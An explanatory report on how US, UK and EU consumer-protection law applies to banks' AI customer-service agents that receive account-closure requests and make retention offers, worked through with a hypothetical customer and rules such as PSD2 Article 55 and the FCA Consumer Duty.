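# Consumer-protection limits on AI agents that handle retention offers and account closure in retail banking

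## What happens when a customer asks an AI agent to close a bank account

When a customer asks to close a current account (a checking account in the United States) or a savings account, a retail bank may respond with a retention offer, which is a benefit such as a fee waiver, a bonus or a better interest rate. Banks also make these offers to customers they expect to leave. Staff used to handle these conversations by phone or in a branch, but banks increasingly use AI agents for customer service. These agents are software built on a language model that converses with customers and can act on their accounts through tools the bank provides. Consumer-protection law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union limits what a bank may say and do when a customer wants to leave. Lawmakers wrote few of those rules with AI agents in mind, so applying the rules to them is largely a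 matter of inference.

### Why banks try to keep accounts

Deposits are a cheap source of funding for banks. A bank pays little or no interest on most current accounts, lends or invests the money at a higher rate, and keeps the difference. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* puts the European revenue pool from deposits at more than $100 billion. Much of that revenue depends on customers leaving their money where it is. US lenders have told regulators that customers' own AI agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi does not let any third-party agent log in to customer accounts, so a Citi customer cannot currently use her own agent to close her account through the bank's app.

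Banks also earn fees and further sales from an account, on top of the deposit margin. The bank that receives someone's salary sees what they earn and spend, so it is well placed to sell them a credit card or a mortgage.

To keep a customer, a bank usually offers to waive the monthly fee for a while, pay a bonus, raise the savings rate, or move the customer to one of its cheaper accounts. Offers vary, and banks may choose who gets them by customers' value or likelihood of leaving. Companies with many account holders often send customers who want to leave to a dedicated retention desk. Employees there typically follow a script in which they ask why the customer is leaving, match an offer to the answer, and try another if the customer declines. Managers track the share of callers who stay, often called the "save rate", and may tie bonuses to it. Banks publish very little about their own desks,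 so this describes general practice, not any named bank. Sacra's *AI support agents vs help desk SaaS*, investor research on customer support across industries, lists "retention, cancel saves & upsells" as the work that automation frees the best human staff to do. On that view, persuading customers to stay would be among the last jobs a company automates.

Some customers leave for reasons other than price. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, considered the case of a woman who was happy with Starling Bank but closed her accounts because her former partner knew the account details. A fee waiver would not have helped her. When she asked to come back some months later, Starling refused because its policy was not to reopen accounts for customers who had left within the last 12 months. Because a closure can be hard to undo, a bank has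 a fair reason to check that the customer is sure.

### Closing an account, step by step

The bank first has to confirm who is asking. At the UK's Al Rayan Bank, a customer who has already logged in confirms her identity again with a passcode, biometrics or a one-time code before she submits the request, according to the bank's *Closing your account*. For joint accounts, NatWest has required both holders of a "two to sign" account to visit a branch, while either holder of a "one to sign" account could close it online.

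The account may also have payments still to go out. A shop may have authorised a card payment that it has not yet collected, and a gym or an electricity company may hold a direct debit, a standing permission to take money from the account. If the bank closes the account too early, those payments fail, and the customer may fall into arrears with a company she thought she had paid. Auswide Bank, in Australia, asks customers to cancel recurring payments and wait until everything pending has cleared.

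The next step is to settle the balance. If the account is overdrawn, the bank will normally want repayment before closing it. If the account is in credit, somebody has to move the money. RBS's *How do I close my account?* tells customers to bring the balance to £0 themselves before they start. Al Rayan asks where to send any remaining funds, and requires an answer even from customers who have none. Ulster Bank's *If I close my account will I receive a charge?* says that closing is free but that the customer may still owe interest and charges that the bank has not yet collected.

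Finally, the bank closes the account and, ideally, confirms this in writing with the date and final balance. The customer will want that confirmation if a fee or failed payment turns up later.

No step in this sequence requires a retention offer, but a bank could make one at almost any point. After its checklist, Auswide mildly encourages customers to stay by suggesting that they compare the account with its other products before closing it. A bank may also limit the channels through which customers can close an account. Most accounts at the UK's Nationwide can be closed only in a branch or through its internet bank, and not by phone, according to Nationwide's *Close your account*. If a bank excludes chat in the same way, an AI agent can help most by sending the customer straight to the right page.

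### From scripted chatbot to language-model agent

Banks had chatbots long before they had language models. Ceba, which Commonwealth Bank launched in Australia, could recognise about 60,000 phrasings of requests for some 200 tasks (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). These older chatbots match the customer's words to a task and then follow a script that staff wrote in advance. In an April 2021 review on Smart Money People, a NatWest customer described typing "close business account" to the bank's assistant, Cora, and completing the request with check boxes. A scripted chatbot makes a retention offer only if someone included one in the script, and a compliance officer can read every sentence it can display.

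An agent built on a language model writes each reply anew. On each turn, the model receives a text containing the bank's instructions (the text and settings that tell the agent what to do), the conversation so far, data about the customer, and descriptions of the available tools, and it generates a continuation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, includes a working example of such instructions. In a few lines, they tell the agent to be helpful, always follow the policy inserted below, and on each turn either send the user a message or make a tool call, but not both. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, such as a request for an account's recent transactions. The model has no direct access to the account, so ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next turn.

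An agent's tools therefore determine what it can do, however fluent it is. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), another test suite, gives its banking agent tools to look up accounts, make payments, lock cards, file disputes and transfer the customer to human staff, but no tool to close an account. An agent with only these tools could discuss closure but not carry it out, so to proceed it would have to transfer the customer to staff.

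A bank can put a rule such as "make three offers first" in the model's instructions, which the model will follow most of the time, though this isn't guaranteed. Alternatively, the bank's engineers can build the rule into the closure tool, so that the software rejects every attempt to close an account until the log contains three offers. The two designs look the same to the customer, but the second is much clearer evidence of what the bank intended.

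*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably AI agents follow a bank's procedures, using an imaginary bank. The bank has 698 internal documents, including eligibility rules for closing accounts and a retention protocol for credit cards. The 97 test tasks include opening and closing accounts. The agent has to search the documents for the relevant rule, and often to learn that the tool it needs exists. An average task requires about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Even when the researchers gave the models exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%.

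Those models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a bank could deploy today. The types of error may still be relevant. Some agents believed a customer who said that the bank had approved all her disputes, and credited the money without checking. Others carried out requests in the order the customer made them, although the first blocked the second. At closure, an agent could similarly take the customer's word that no payments are pending, or cancel the account before moving the money.

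Banks can limit such risks. Gradient Labs, an OpenAI customer, builds support agents for banks. OpenAI reports that staff can run simulated conversations before launch and choose which types of request the AI handles, starting with the less risky ones. Someone at the bank therefore decides whether an agent handles closures at all.

### What banks' agents do in 2026

British banks have disclosed the most about agents that act on accounts. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) describes an assistant, launched on 20 March, that sets up savings goals and regular transfers, organises bill payments and answers questions about spending. Revolut's *Getting started with AIR* calls AIR an "execution engine"; it can block payments to a merchant and manage subscriptions. The Paypers reports that it can also freeze cards. Sensitive actions need the customer's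 biometric approval, according to FinTech Weekly's *Revolut Launches AIR, An In-App AI Assistant, to 13 Million UK Customers*. NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* reports that Cora handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025, and that generative AI powered 21 of the bank's "customer journeys" by the end of that year, up from four. The bank also planned to give 25,000 customers an agentic financial assistant within Cora by the end of March 2026, and NatWest Group promised to add fraud reporting by conversation next.

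The American examples are more cautious. Bank of America's EricaAssist works alongside human service staff, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026). Fifth Third has added AI to its app as a navigational aid to help customers reach what they need in fewer steps, according to Crosman's *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (2026). Chime, a financial technology company rather than a bank, has gone further. Its chief operating officer said at an event covered by CX Dive that AI and automation handle 70% of its customer interactions.

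None of these companies lists account closure or retention offers among the things its agent does. NatWest's Cora may still handle closures, because NatWest does not itemise the 21 journeys and the 2021 review suggests that the older, scripted Cora could take a customer through one. That is weak evidence, since it comes from a single anonymous review. The other companies not mentioning closures is also weak evidence that their agents don't handle them, since a bank has little reason to advertise how it treats customers who leave.

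Vendors discuss retention more openly. *Agentic AI in banking*, a marketing article from the software company Kore.ai, describes an agent that detects when a loyal customer's activity is moving to a competitor and contacts the customer, perhaps with a "re-engagement offer". Parloa's *8 bank churn reduction strategies that actually work in 2026* (2026) urges banks to identify customers who are drifting away before they close their accounts. These articles show what vendors are selling, but they aren't evidence that any bank has bought it.

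An AI agent that handles most of a bank's customer conversations will receive requests to close accounts whether or not anyone planned for them, because customers type their requests into whatever box the bank puts in front of them. The agent has to respond somehow, for example by sending a link, handing over the conversation, making an offer or closing the account.

### Maya's request

Maya, a hypothetical customer, pays a $12 monthly fee for a bank account that holds $900. She writes to her bank's AI agent, "Please close my account." The agent has a tool that closes accounts, but the bank has instructed it to make three retention offers before using it.

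The fee comes to $144 a year, or 16% of Maya's balance. If the bank earns an assumed three percentage points on her deposit, the deposit brings in another $27. Waiving the fee permanently would therefore cost the bank nearly as much as losing her as a customer. Waiving it for three months costs only $36, and if Maya then forgets about the matter, she pays $108 over the rest of the year, which gives the bank a reason to prefer temporary offers.

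Maya has given no reason for leaving and has asked no question. A sensible employee would check her identity, ask where to send the $900, warn her about any pending payment, and perhaps mention once any no-fee account the bank offers. The agent must present three offers, but its instruction doesn't specify whether to put them all in one message or wait for a reply to each, or whether a flat "no" declines all three or only the first. Maya might give up and close the chat after the second offer, believing she has done enough to close the account. If the next fee falls due before she finds out that the account is still open, she loses $12.

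### Who makes and enforces the rules

The law that governs this exchange depends on where Maya banks. In the United States, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules under the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which forbids unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). The CFPB, which published a report on banking chatbots in 2023, supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets. For smaller banks, that job falls mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Truth in Savings Act and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act also apply to deposit accounts, and state attorneys general and banking departments enforce state law. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* notes that the federal statutes on unfair and deceptive practices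 still apply to AI-driven decisions. Colorado, California and New York have begun to add their own measures.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the main authority in the United Kingdom. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its Banking: Conduct of Business Sourcebook and the Payment Services Regulations 2017 cover how accounts are run. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the general consumer law in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. An individual customer complains first to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

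The European Union legislates through directives, which each member state must write into its own law, and regulations, which apply directly. The relevant directives are the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the Payment Accounts Directive, the second Payment Services Directive and the 2023 directive on financial services contracts concluded at a distance. The relevant regulations are the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act. National bodies such as BaFin in Germany and the Central Bank of Ireland do most of the enforcement, while the European Banking Authority issues guidelines for banks and their supervisors.

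## When a request to leave binds the bank

Maya's message, "Please close my account", is a closure instruction, meaning a customer's statement that obliges the bank to start closing the account. European payment law and general contract law suggest that such an instruction must meet four conditions. It must come from the account holder or someone entitled to act for them, identify the account, express a decision, and reach the bank by a route that the law or the contract accepts.

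Many messages about leaving do not meet those conditions. "How do I close my account?" is a question, and the bank owes the customer an answer. "At this price I may as well go elsewhere" is a threat to leave. The customer is inviting the bank to bargain but hasn't asked it to do anything to the account. "You charged me twice" is a complaint, which UK rules define as any expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. Complaints have their own deadline, normally 15 business days for a reply about payment services. "I'm moving to another bank, please send everything over" is a request to switch, which follows a separate procedure that can fail if the old bank closes the account too soon.

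### The right to leave in the EU and the UK

European law treats a current account as part of a "framework contract", an agreement that governs a customer's future payments and may set up the account used for them. Closing the account means ending that contract, and the Croatian National Bank's *When can I close my bank account without paying a fee?* (2018) uses the two terms interchangeably.

Article 55 of the second Payment Services Directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), lets customers end their contract with the bank at any time, unless the contract sets a notice period, which cannot exceed one month. Termination is free once the contract has run for six months. Before that, the bank may charge only an appropriate amount in line with its costs. Customers owe regular fees only up to the date of termination, and the bank must refund any they paid in advance for the period after it.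 Member states may give customers better terms, but not worse.

Suppose Maya's bank is in Ireland and takes a €12 monthly fee on the first day of a 30-day month. If she terminates on the tenth and her contract has no notice period, the bank keeps €4 and owes her €8. If the contract required a month's notice, she would pay for all of that month and about ten days of the next.

A customer has a stronger right to leave when the bank changes the terms. Under Article 54, the bank has to propose a change at least two months before it applies, and a customer who rejects it can leave free of charge on any day before then. If Maya were leaving because the bank had just announced the €12 fee, she would not have to give notice or pay a closing charge.

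In the UK, regulation 51 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) gives customers nearly the same rights, including the one-month limit on notice, free termination after six months and the refund of prepaid fees. Parliament has since amended it so that providers generally have to give 90 days' notice and explain their reasons when they end an indefinite contract made on or after 28 April 2026, according to Financial Institutions News' *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*. *New Termination Provisions for PSR contracts* (Gregory and Karacosta, 2026) explains that this change protects customers whose bank wants to end the relationship. The change doesn't lengthen the notice a departing customer must give.

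The EU is replacing its directive with a regulation that will apply directly in every member state. Article 23 of the compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) still lets customers leave at any time with at most a month's notice, but makes termination free after three months instead of six. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote on 2 November, when Berryman (2026) described the procedure in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, so the regulation was not yet law. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* gives a start date 18 to 21 months after publication, while Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* gives 21 months after entry into force for most of the regulation. On either timetable, Article 55 of the current directive will probably govern closures until at least the middle of 2028.

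The right to close a savings account on request is less certain. In a 2018 case about ING-DiBa in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online savings account is not a "payment account" under the first Payment Services Directive if customers can pay in and withdraw only through a linked current account. The second directive defines the term the same way, so customers with such an account may have to rely on their contract for the right to close it.

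Neither Article 55 nor regulation 51 prescribes a form of words or mentions chat or AI. Neither makes the right depend on giving a reason, hearing an offer or getting the bank's agreement. It therefore seems that Maya's notice takes effect without the bank's consent, and that the bank cannot postpone it by instructing the agent to make three offers first. How many offers the agent may make while the closure is under way depends on the separate test for unreasonable barriers.

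### Switching to another bank

A customer who switches banks normally deals with the new one. The EU's Payment Accounts Directive covers switches within one member state between accounts in the same currency. Under it, the customer authorises the new bank to run the switch, and the new bank has two business days to contact the old one. The old bank then has five business days to send lists of the customer's standing orders, direct debits and recurring incoming payments, and the new bank has another five to set them up. On the date the customer chose, the old bank transfers the balance and closes the account. If outstanding obligations prevent the closure, it must tell the customer immediately. The whole process takes about two and a half weeks. Member states may run a different scheme if it is clearly in consumers' interest and no slower.

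The UK's Current Account Switch Service completes a switch in seven working days. It moves the payments and the balance, closes the old account, and redirects payments sent to the old account to the new one for at least three years. If something goes wrong, the customer gets back any interest and charges that result.

The switching service works only if the old account is open when the switch starts. If Maya tells her bank's agent, "I'm switching to Nationwide", and the agent immediately closes the account, her payments won't be redirected and her salary may bounce. The agent should leave the account open and explain that she has to apply to Nationwide. The United States has no national equivalent, so customers there usually move their payments themselves and then ask the old bank to close the account.

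### What fills the gap in US federal law

Federal law sets no general deadline for closing a deposit account at the customer's request. The Truth in Savings Act and its Regulation DD don't set one, but they require the bank to disclose, before the customer opens the account, any fee for closing it and whether she will lose accrued interest if she closes it before the bank credits that interest.

The nearest thing to a deadline is in Regulation Z, which covers credit. If a cardholder overpays by more than $1 and requests a refund in writing, the card issuer must pay it within seven business days. If she doesn't ask, the issuer must make a good-faith effort to return any overpayment that has been on the account for more than six months. Maya's $900 is a deposit, so neither period applies.

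State law comes closer to a definition. Section 4-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some version, lets a customer close an account by an order describing the account "with reasonable certainty". The order must arrive at a time and in a manner that give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. "Please close my account" is certain enough if Maya has only one account, and a bank whose agent has a closure tool needs very little time to act. But the section is mainly about whether the bank may charge the account for a check it pays after the order. It doesn't set a date for returning the balance or address monthly fees, and the bank can vary much of it by contract.

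The account contract therefore sets most of the terms that matter to Maya, such as whether she may close by chat, whether the balance has to be zero first, and when the monthly fee stops. Federal law also bans unfair, deceptive, or abusive practices, and the CFPB has applied that ban to slow refunds. In May 2024 it issued an order against Chime, a financial technology company whose policy was to refund customers within 14 days after their accounts closed. Thousands of customers waited longer, many of them for weeks or months. The CFPB found the delays unfair and ordered Chime to pay customers at least $1.3 million, plus a $3.25 million penalty. Chime attributed most of the delays to a vendor's configuration error in 2020 and 2021.

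The order binds only Chime, and Chime settled, so no court tested the CFPB's reasoning. It is still the best federal guide to what counts as late. The CFPB had no statutory deadline to enforce, so it measured Chime against the period Chime had set for itself. A bank whose agent tells customers "you'll have your money within five days" may also be setting its own deadline. The case also suggests that a technical fault is a weak excuse when customers are waiting for money they need to live on.

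In a May 2023 circular, the CFPB also took the view that when a customer has closed an account, a bank may act unfairly by reopening it without her permission in order to process a payment. If Maya's gym tried to collect a payment after closure, reopening the account could restart the $12 fee and push her into overdraft. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The circular was never binding, and the statute it interpreted is unchanged, so a regulator or state attorney general could still make the same argument. The CFPB had already made it in a 2019 order against USAA Federal Savings Bank.

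### Reading what customers type

Customers seldom write as plainly as Maya. English courts read a notice as a reasonable recipient who knew the background would understand it. In *Mannai Investment v Eagle Star* (1997), a tenant gave notice to end a lease on 12 January when the lease allowed only 13 January. The House of Lords held by three to two that the notice was valid, because the landlord could not have doubted what the tenant meant. But Lord Hoffmann added that if the lease had required notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper would have failed, however clear the tenant's intention.

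Both halves of that reasoning apply to chat, although no court appears to have applied them to a bank's AI agent. The agent has to recognise a request to close an account even if the customer never uses the words "closure instruction". But if the contract validly requires customers to close through the internet bank, a chat message may not end the contract, and the agent should then send the customer to the right page. Maya's bank would struggle to use this defence, because it gave the agent a tool that closes accounts.

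A customer who says "I'm thinking of leaving" has not instructed the bank to close the account. They may want information, a better price or just a reaction. The agent can ask what the problem is or explain how to close the account, but it should not close it. It can also mention an offer, because the customer has not yet made a decision that the offer could delay.

"Close it unless you drop the fee" is harder. Maya has said what should happen if the fee stays, and only the bank can decide whether it does. If the bank refuses to drop it, her message becomes an instruction to close the account, even though it could be read as bargaining because she would evidently stay for the right price. A three-month waiver doesn't obviously count as dropping the fee, so the agent should state the offer and ask one question: "I can waive the fee for three months but not permanently. Do you want that, or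 shall I close the account?" If the agent can't change the fee at all, it has nothing to negotiate with and should close the account.

A closure request inside a complaint is easy to miss. Suppose Maya writes, "You took the fee twice in October, nobody answered my last message, I want the second $12 back and the account closed." Her message is both a complaint and a closure instruction, which have different deadlines. Software that gives each message a single label will probably file it as a complaint, and Maya's account could then stay open for weeks while someone investigates a $12 fee. A language model can recognise both requests, but the bank has to instruct it to act on both. The bank should also record where to send the refund before it closes the account that would have received it.

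An agent that closes an account because of a passing remark can cause failed payments and a loss that is hard to undo, as the Starling customer found when the bank refused to take her back within a year. An agent that misses an instruction to close may cost the customer a monthly fee. This difference is a good reason to ask one confirming question when a message is unclear, but it doesn't justify asking again after a clear answer or making an offer instead of asking.

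### When the agent misses the instruction

If Maya's message was a valid notice, the agent's failure to recognise it probably doesn't change when it took effect. The English Court of Appeal decided a similar question in *The Brimnes* (1974). A shipowner sent a telex withdrawing a ship from charter, and it arrived during the charterer's ordinary business hours, but the staff didn't read it until the next morning. The court held that the notice took effect when it arrived. A bank that keeps its chat window open day and night has an even weaker argument that nobody was there to read the message.

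In the United States, section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code has a comparable rule. A notice to an organisation takes effect, at the latest, when it would have reached the responsible individual if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on important information. Whether a bank met that standard would then depend on how well it tested and monitored the agent. If the bank knew that the agent often filed closure requests as complaints and did not correct the problem, it would struggle to show that its routines were reasonable.

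In the Irish example, Maya writes on the tenth, the agent misses the instruction, and the bank takes another €12 on the first of the next month. If she notices on the fifteenth, the bank owes her €8 from the first month and all of the second fee, €20 in total, under Article 55, assuming her contract has no notice period. In the United States, she would have to argue from her contract or from the ban on unfair practices. The sum is small for one customer, but an agent repeats its errors. A bank that receives 100,000 closure requests a year and misses 2% of them would wrongly keep 2,000 accounts open.

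The same reasoning applies when the agent understands the instruction but presents the offers before acting on it. Maya's notice dates from her first message. If she then accepts an offer, she withdraws the notice, and the bank will agree to that. If she closes the chat after the second offer without replying, she hasn't accepted anything, and her silence is poor evidence that she changed her mind. An agent that logs such a conversation as "customer retained" records the wrong result.

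A bank may still check who is writing before it moves $900. If the check confirms that it is Maya, nothing in Article 55 or regulation 51 postpones the date of her notice until the check ends. The safest practice is to record the time of the first clear message and calculate fees from then, whatever happens later in the conversation.

### When the customer's own AI agent gives the instruction

Instead of writing the message herself, Maya could tell her own AI agent to get rid of the account, and that agent could contact the bank's agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks have already tracked customers' agents contacting call centres, and that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account is what the user asked for.

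The closest UK rule is PRIN 2A.6.5R in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.6 Consumer Duty*. If a customer has authorised "a person" to assist in the conduct of her affairs (the rule's example is a power of attorney), the firm must give that person the same level of support as it would give her. The FCA's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and unincorporated bodies. Software is none of these, so a customer's AI agent cannot claim the right for itself.

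The company that operates the agent might be able to, if Maya has authorised it to act for her. But the rule excludes representatives that the FCA regulates. The bank owes a regulated firm only a duty to deal with its reasonable requests effectively and in good time, so on a literal reading an unregulated start-up acting for Maya is entitled to more than a regulated one. The FCA probably didn't intend that result, and the first dispute may overturn it.

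If Maya runs the software herself, the simplest view is that she is the only person involved and the agent is her tool, like a word processor. On this view, the bank owes her its ordinary duties of support, which apply through any channel. The bank has to decide whether the message really came from Maya, but it doesn't matter whether software wrote it.

American law is similar. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars anyone from denying legal effect to a contract or other record solely because an "electronic agent" helped create or deliver it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A closure message from Maya's agent could meet that test. But the Act doesn't require a bank to accept electronic messages through every channel, and large banks have been closing the most obvious one.

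Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking such agents, according to Mills. Citi said in a statement that it still lets customers authorise read-only access through approved providers (Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). Customers have often given an agent their password, which breaks the bank's terms of service, Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Banks have warned that customers could be liable for their agents' mistakes (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*).

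These restrictions mainly cover logging in and moving money. They don't settle what a bank should do when it is clearly told that Maya wants to close her account, whether the message is sent by chat or read out over the phone. Lawyers expect disputes over customers' agents to test the limits of consumer-protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

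A bank has good reason not to act on the agent's message alone, since a thief's agent could send the same words with a different destination for the $900. It has much less reason to ignore the message, because it could ask Maya to confirm in its own app, which takes her a few seconds. If she confirms, the better argument is that her notice dates from the agent's message, because she had already authorised it.

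The same problem arises in reverse when a customer's agent accepts a retention offer. If the bank's agent offers a three-month waiver and Maya's agent accepts, the bank might want to treat that as her agreement to stay. But if the bank won't close an account on an agent's word because it can't tell whether the customer authorised the closure, it has no better ground for keeping the account open on that agent's word.

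## How far a bank may go to keep a customer

A bank may try to change a departing customer's mind. The UK regulator's guidance expressly accepts retention offers, and neither EU law nor US federal law bans them outright. An offer of a cheaper account may also benefit someone who is leaving over the price. The law restricts how an offer affects the closure. An agent can mention an offer while it closes the account, so that the customer can ignore the offer and still leave. Most of the legal risk arises when the agent instead delays the closure until the customer answers, as Maya's bank has told its agent to do three times.

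### The UK rule on barriers to leaving

The Consumer Duty has the most explicit text. PRIN 2A.6.2R, a binding rule in the FCA Handbook, requires firms to design and deliver their support so that customers don't face unreasonable barriers, including when they want to cancel a contract or end their relationship with the firm. The guidance in PRIN 2A.6.3G describes these as barriers likely to make customers take unreasonable additional steps, such as steps that are unreasonably time-consuming, complex or hard to understand, or providing unnecessary information. It also covers unreasonable costs, which include delay, distress and inconvenience as well as exit fees. Under further guidance in PRIN 2A.6.4G, a firm is unlikely to comply if customers wait disproportionately longer to cancel a product than to buy one. These provisions apply to every channel, so they cover a chat with an AI agent.

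The same binding rule also requires "appropriate friction", which must reduce the risk of harm and give customers enough opportunity to understand and assess their options. Appropriate friction doesn't count as an unreasonable barrier. An identity check or a warning about an unpaid direct debit clearly qualifies. A bank could argue that an offer qualifies too, because Maya can't assess her options if she doesn't know that the bank has a no-fee account. That is a fair argument for telling her about the account once, but it hardly justifies making her refuse three offers, particularly if the best one comes last. Hearing about two short fee waivers before a permanently free account would only delay the information she needs.

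The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) allows "prompts or incentives to retain a customer" as long as they don't unreasonably affect how easily the customer can leave (paragraph 9.27). Its benchmark is that leaving should be at least as easy as joining (paragraphs 9.5 and 9.26). Firms should be able to justify any extra step with evidence that it benefits customers (paragraph 9.21). Maya's bank would find that difficult for the second and third offers, because the figure it most likely has is its save rate, which measures the benefit to the bank.

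In one of the FCA's examples of poor practice, which is close to Maya's case, a firm makes customers phone if they want to switch to another provider, then puts them through a lengthy process to encourage them to stay. The FCA regards this as an unreasonable barrier if it prevents customers from pursuing their financial objectives. It also says that customers who took out a product online shouldn't normally have to visit a branch to close it. Nationwide refuses to close most accounts by phone, but this looks acceptable because its customers can use the internet bank instead.

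Three offers in a chat take far less time than a long phone call, and the FCA sets no maximum number of offers or minutes. But in another of its examples, a firm uses what it knows about its customers. It raises the rate on a savings product but gives the increase only to customers who log in and find a discreet button, a design it chose because its own analysis showed that many would never press the button. A bank that can see from its chat logs that customers stop replying after the second offer has the same kind of knowledge. The FCA suggests that firms monitor retention figures and abandoned calls, and expects them to act on problems they find.

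FG22/5 is guidance, and the FCA explains that "should" in it marks something a firm ought to consider but doesn't necessarily have to do. So a bank that makes leaving slightly harder than joining hasn't automatically broken a rule. It would still have to explain why the extra difficulty isn't an unreasonable barrier under PRIN 2A.6.2R, a binding rule.

The rule on barriers and its guidance have not changed since July 2023, although the provision on their scope is dated 26 June 2026. That month the FCA proposed replacing FG22/5 with an updated version. The consultation paper, *Consumer Duty* (2026), keeps the passages on retention and changes only their numbering, so 9.27 would become 9.29. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

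### Pressure and barriers in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats obstruction as a form of pressure. Article 8 bans aggressive practices, in which a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so causes or is likely to cause a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. That decision can be to keep a product. In judging whether a trader used such pressure, Article 9(d) takes into account any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to exercising rights under the contract, including the right to terminate it or switch to another trader.

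The three-offer requirement is a non-contractual barrier because it appears only in the bank's instructions to its agent. If the bank had written it into the contract, the separate directive on unfair contract terms would apply. Saying no three times is hardly onerous, but it could be disproportionate because the bank doesn't need the answers to close the account. Even so, Article 9(d) is only a factor, and an authority would still have to show the effect that Article 8 requires. EU courts assume that the average consumer is reasonably observant, and such a person would probably decline three times and leave. Article 8 would therefore probably allow three brief offers but prohibit an agent from making offers until the customer gives up.

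The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Point 26 covers persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. This fits cold calling better than a chat that Maya started herself. But if the bank kept messaging her in its app for a week after she refused, its conduct would be much closer to what point 26 bans.

### The gaps in Article 16e

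A newer provision, Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, covers the design of financial companies' websites and apps. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 inserted it, and member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. Under the wording reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16e Additional protection regarding online interfaces* (2023), traders must not design or operate their online interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates consumers, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. EU law defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so an AI agent's chat almost certainly qualifies.

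Member states must adopt measures against at least one of three practices:

- giving some choices more prominence than others when asking for a decision
- repeatedly asking consumers to make a choice they have already made
- making it harder to end a service than to subscribe to it

The item on repeated requests describes Maya's second and third offers almost exactly, and the item on ending a service resembles the FCA's benchmark. But two weaknesses in the drafting of Article 16e may prevent it from helping her.

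The ban applies to traders "when concluding financial services contracts at a distance". Maya is ending a contract, so the ban, read literally, doesn't cover her conversation. The best argument against this reading is that the ban's item about ending a service would then apply to almost nothing. Recital 41 in the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) doesn't resolve the conflict, since it also refers to dark patterns "when concluding contracts". No court appears to have ruled on the point.

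The ban could still apply to a retention offer, however. If the agent persuades Maya to move to a different account, she is probably concluding a new contract, so the agent must not manipulate her into it. A three-month fee waiver on her existing account looks more like a change to the old contract. The directive's preamble treats some additions to an account, such as a means of electronic payment, as additional contracts, but it doesn't discuss discounts.

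The other weakness is the phrase "at least one of", which lets a member state pass a law about the prominence of choices and leave out both repeated requests and difficult exits. Maya would then have to rely on the general ban on manipulation. If her country had chosen repeated requests, the agent's second offer would be the likely breach. If it had chosen difficult exits, a court would compare closing the account with opening it. The directive also allows stricter national rules on dark patterns in financial services. A bank that uses the same agent in several countries therefore has to check each national text or design for the strictest.

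Rules on cancellation may not cover banks. Since July 2022, Section 312k of Germany's Civil Code has required companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button, but it exempts financial services.

Directive 2023/2673 is much more precise about customers who change their minds in the first 14 days. A trader that sells online must give them a withdrawal function that is easy to find and available throughout that period. According to the preamble, customers who have already logged in shouldn't have to identify themselves again, and the trader should ask them to confirm their decision to prevent accidental withdrawals. The trader must then acknowledge the withdrawal without undue delay. If Maya had opened her account ten days ago, she could use this function to leave. After the period ends, the directive doesn't require an equivalent function for closing the account.

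On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader reform, the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a directly applicable regulation that keeps the directive's substance and adds nearly twenty obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 9(d) would therefore probably survive in some form. The proposal also covers manipulative design, subscriptions and AI agents that act on people's behalf, and the Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

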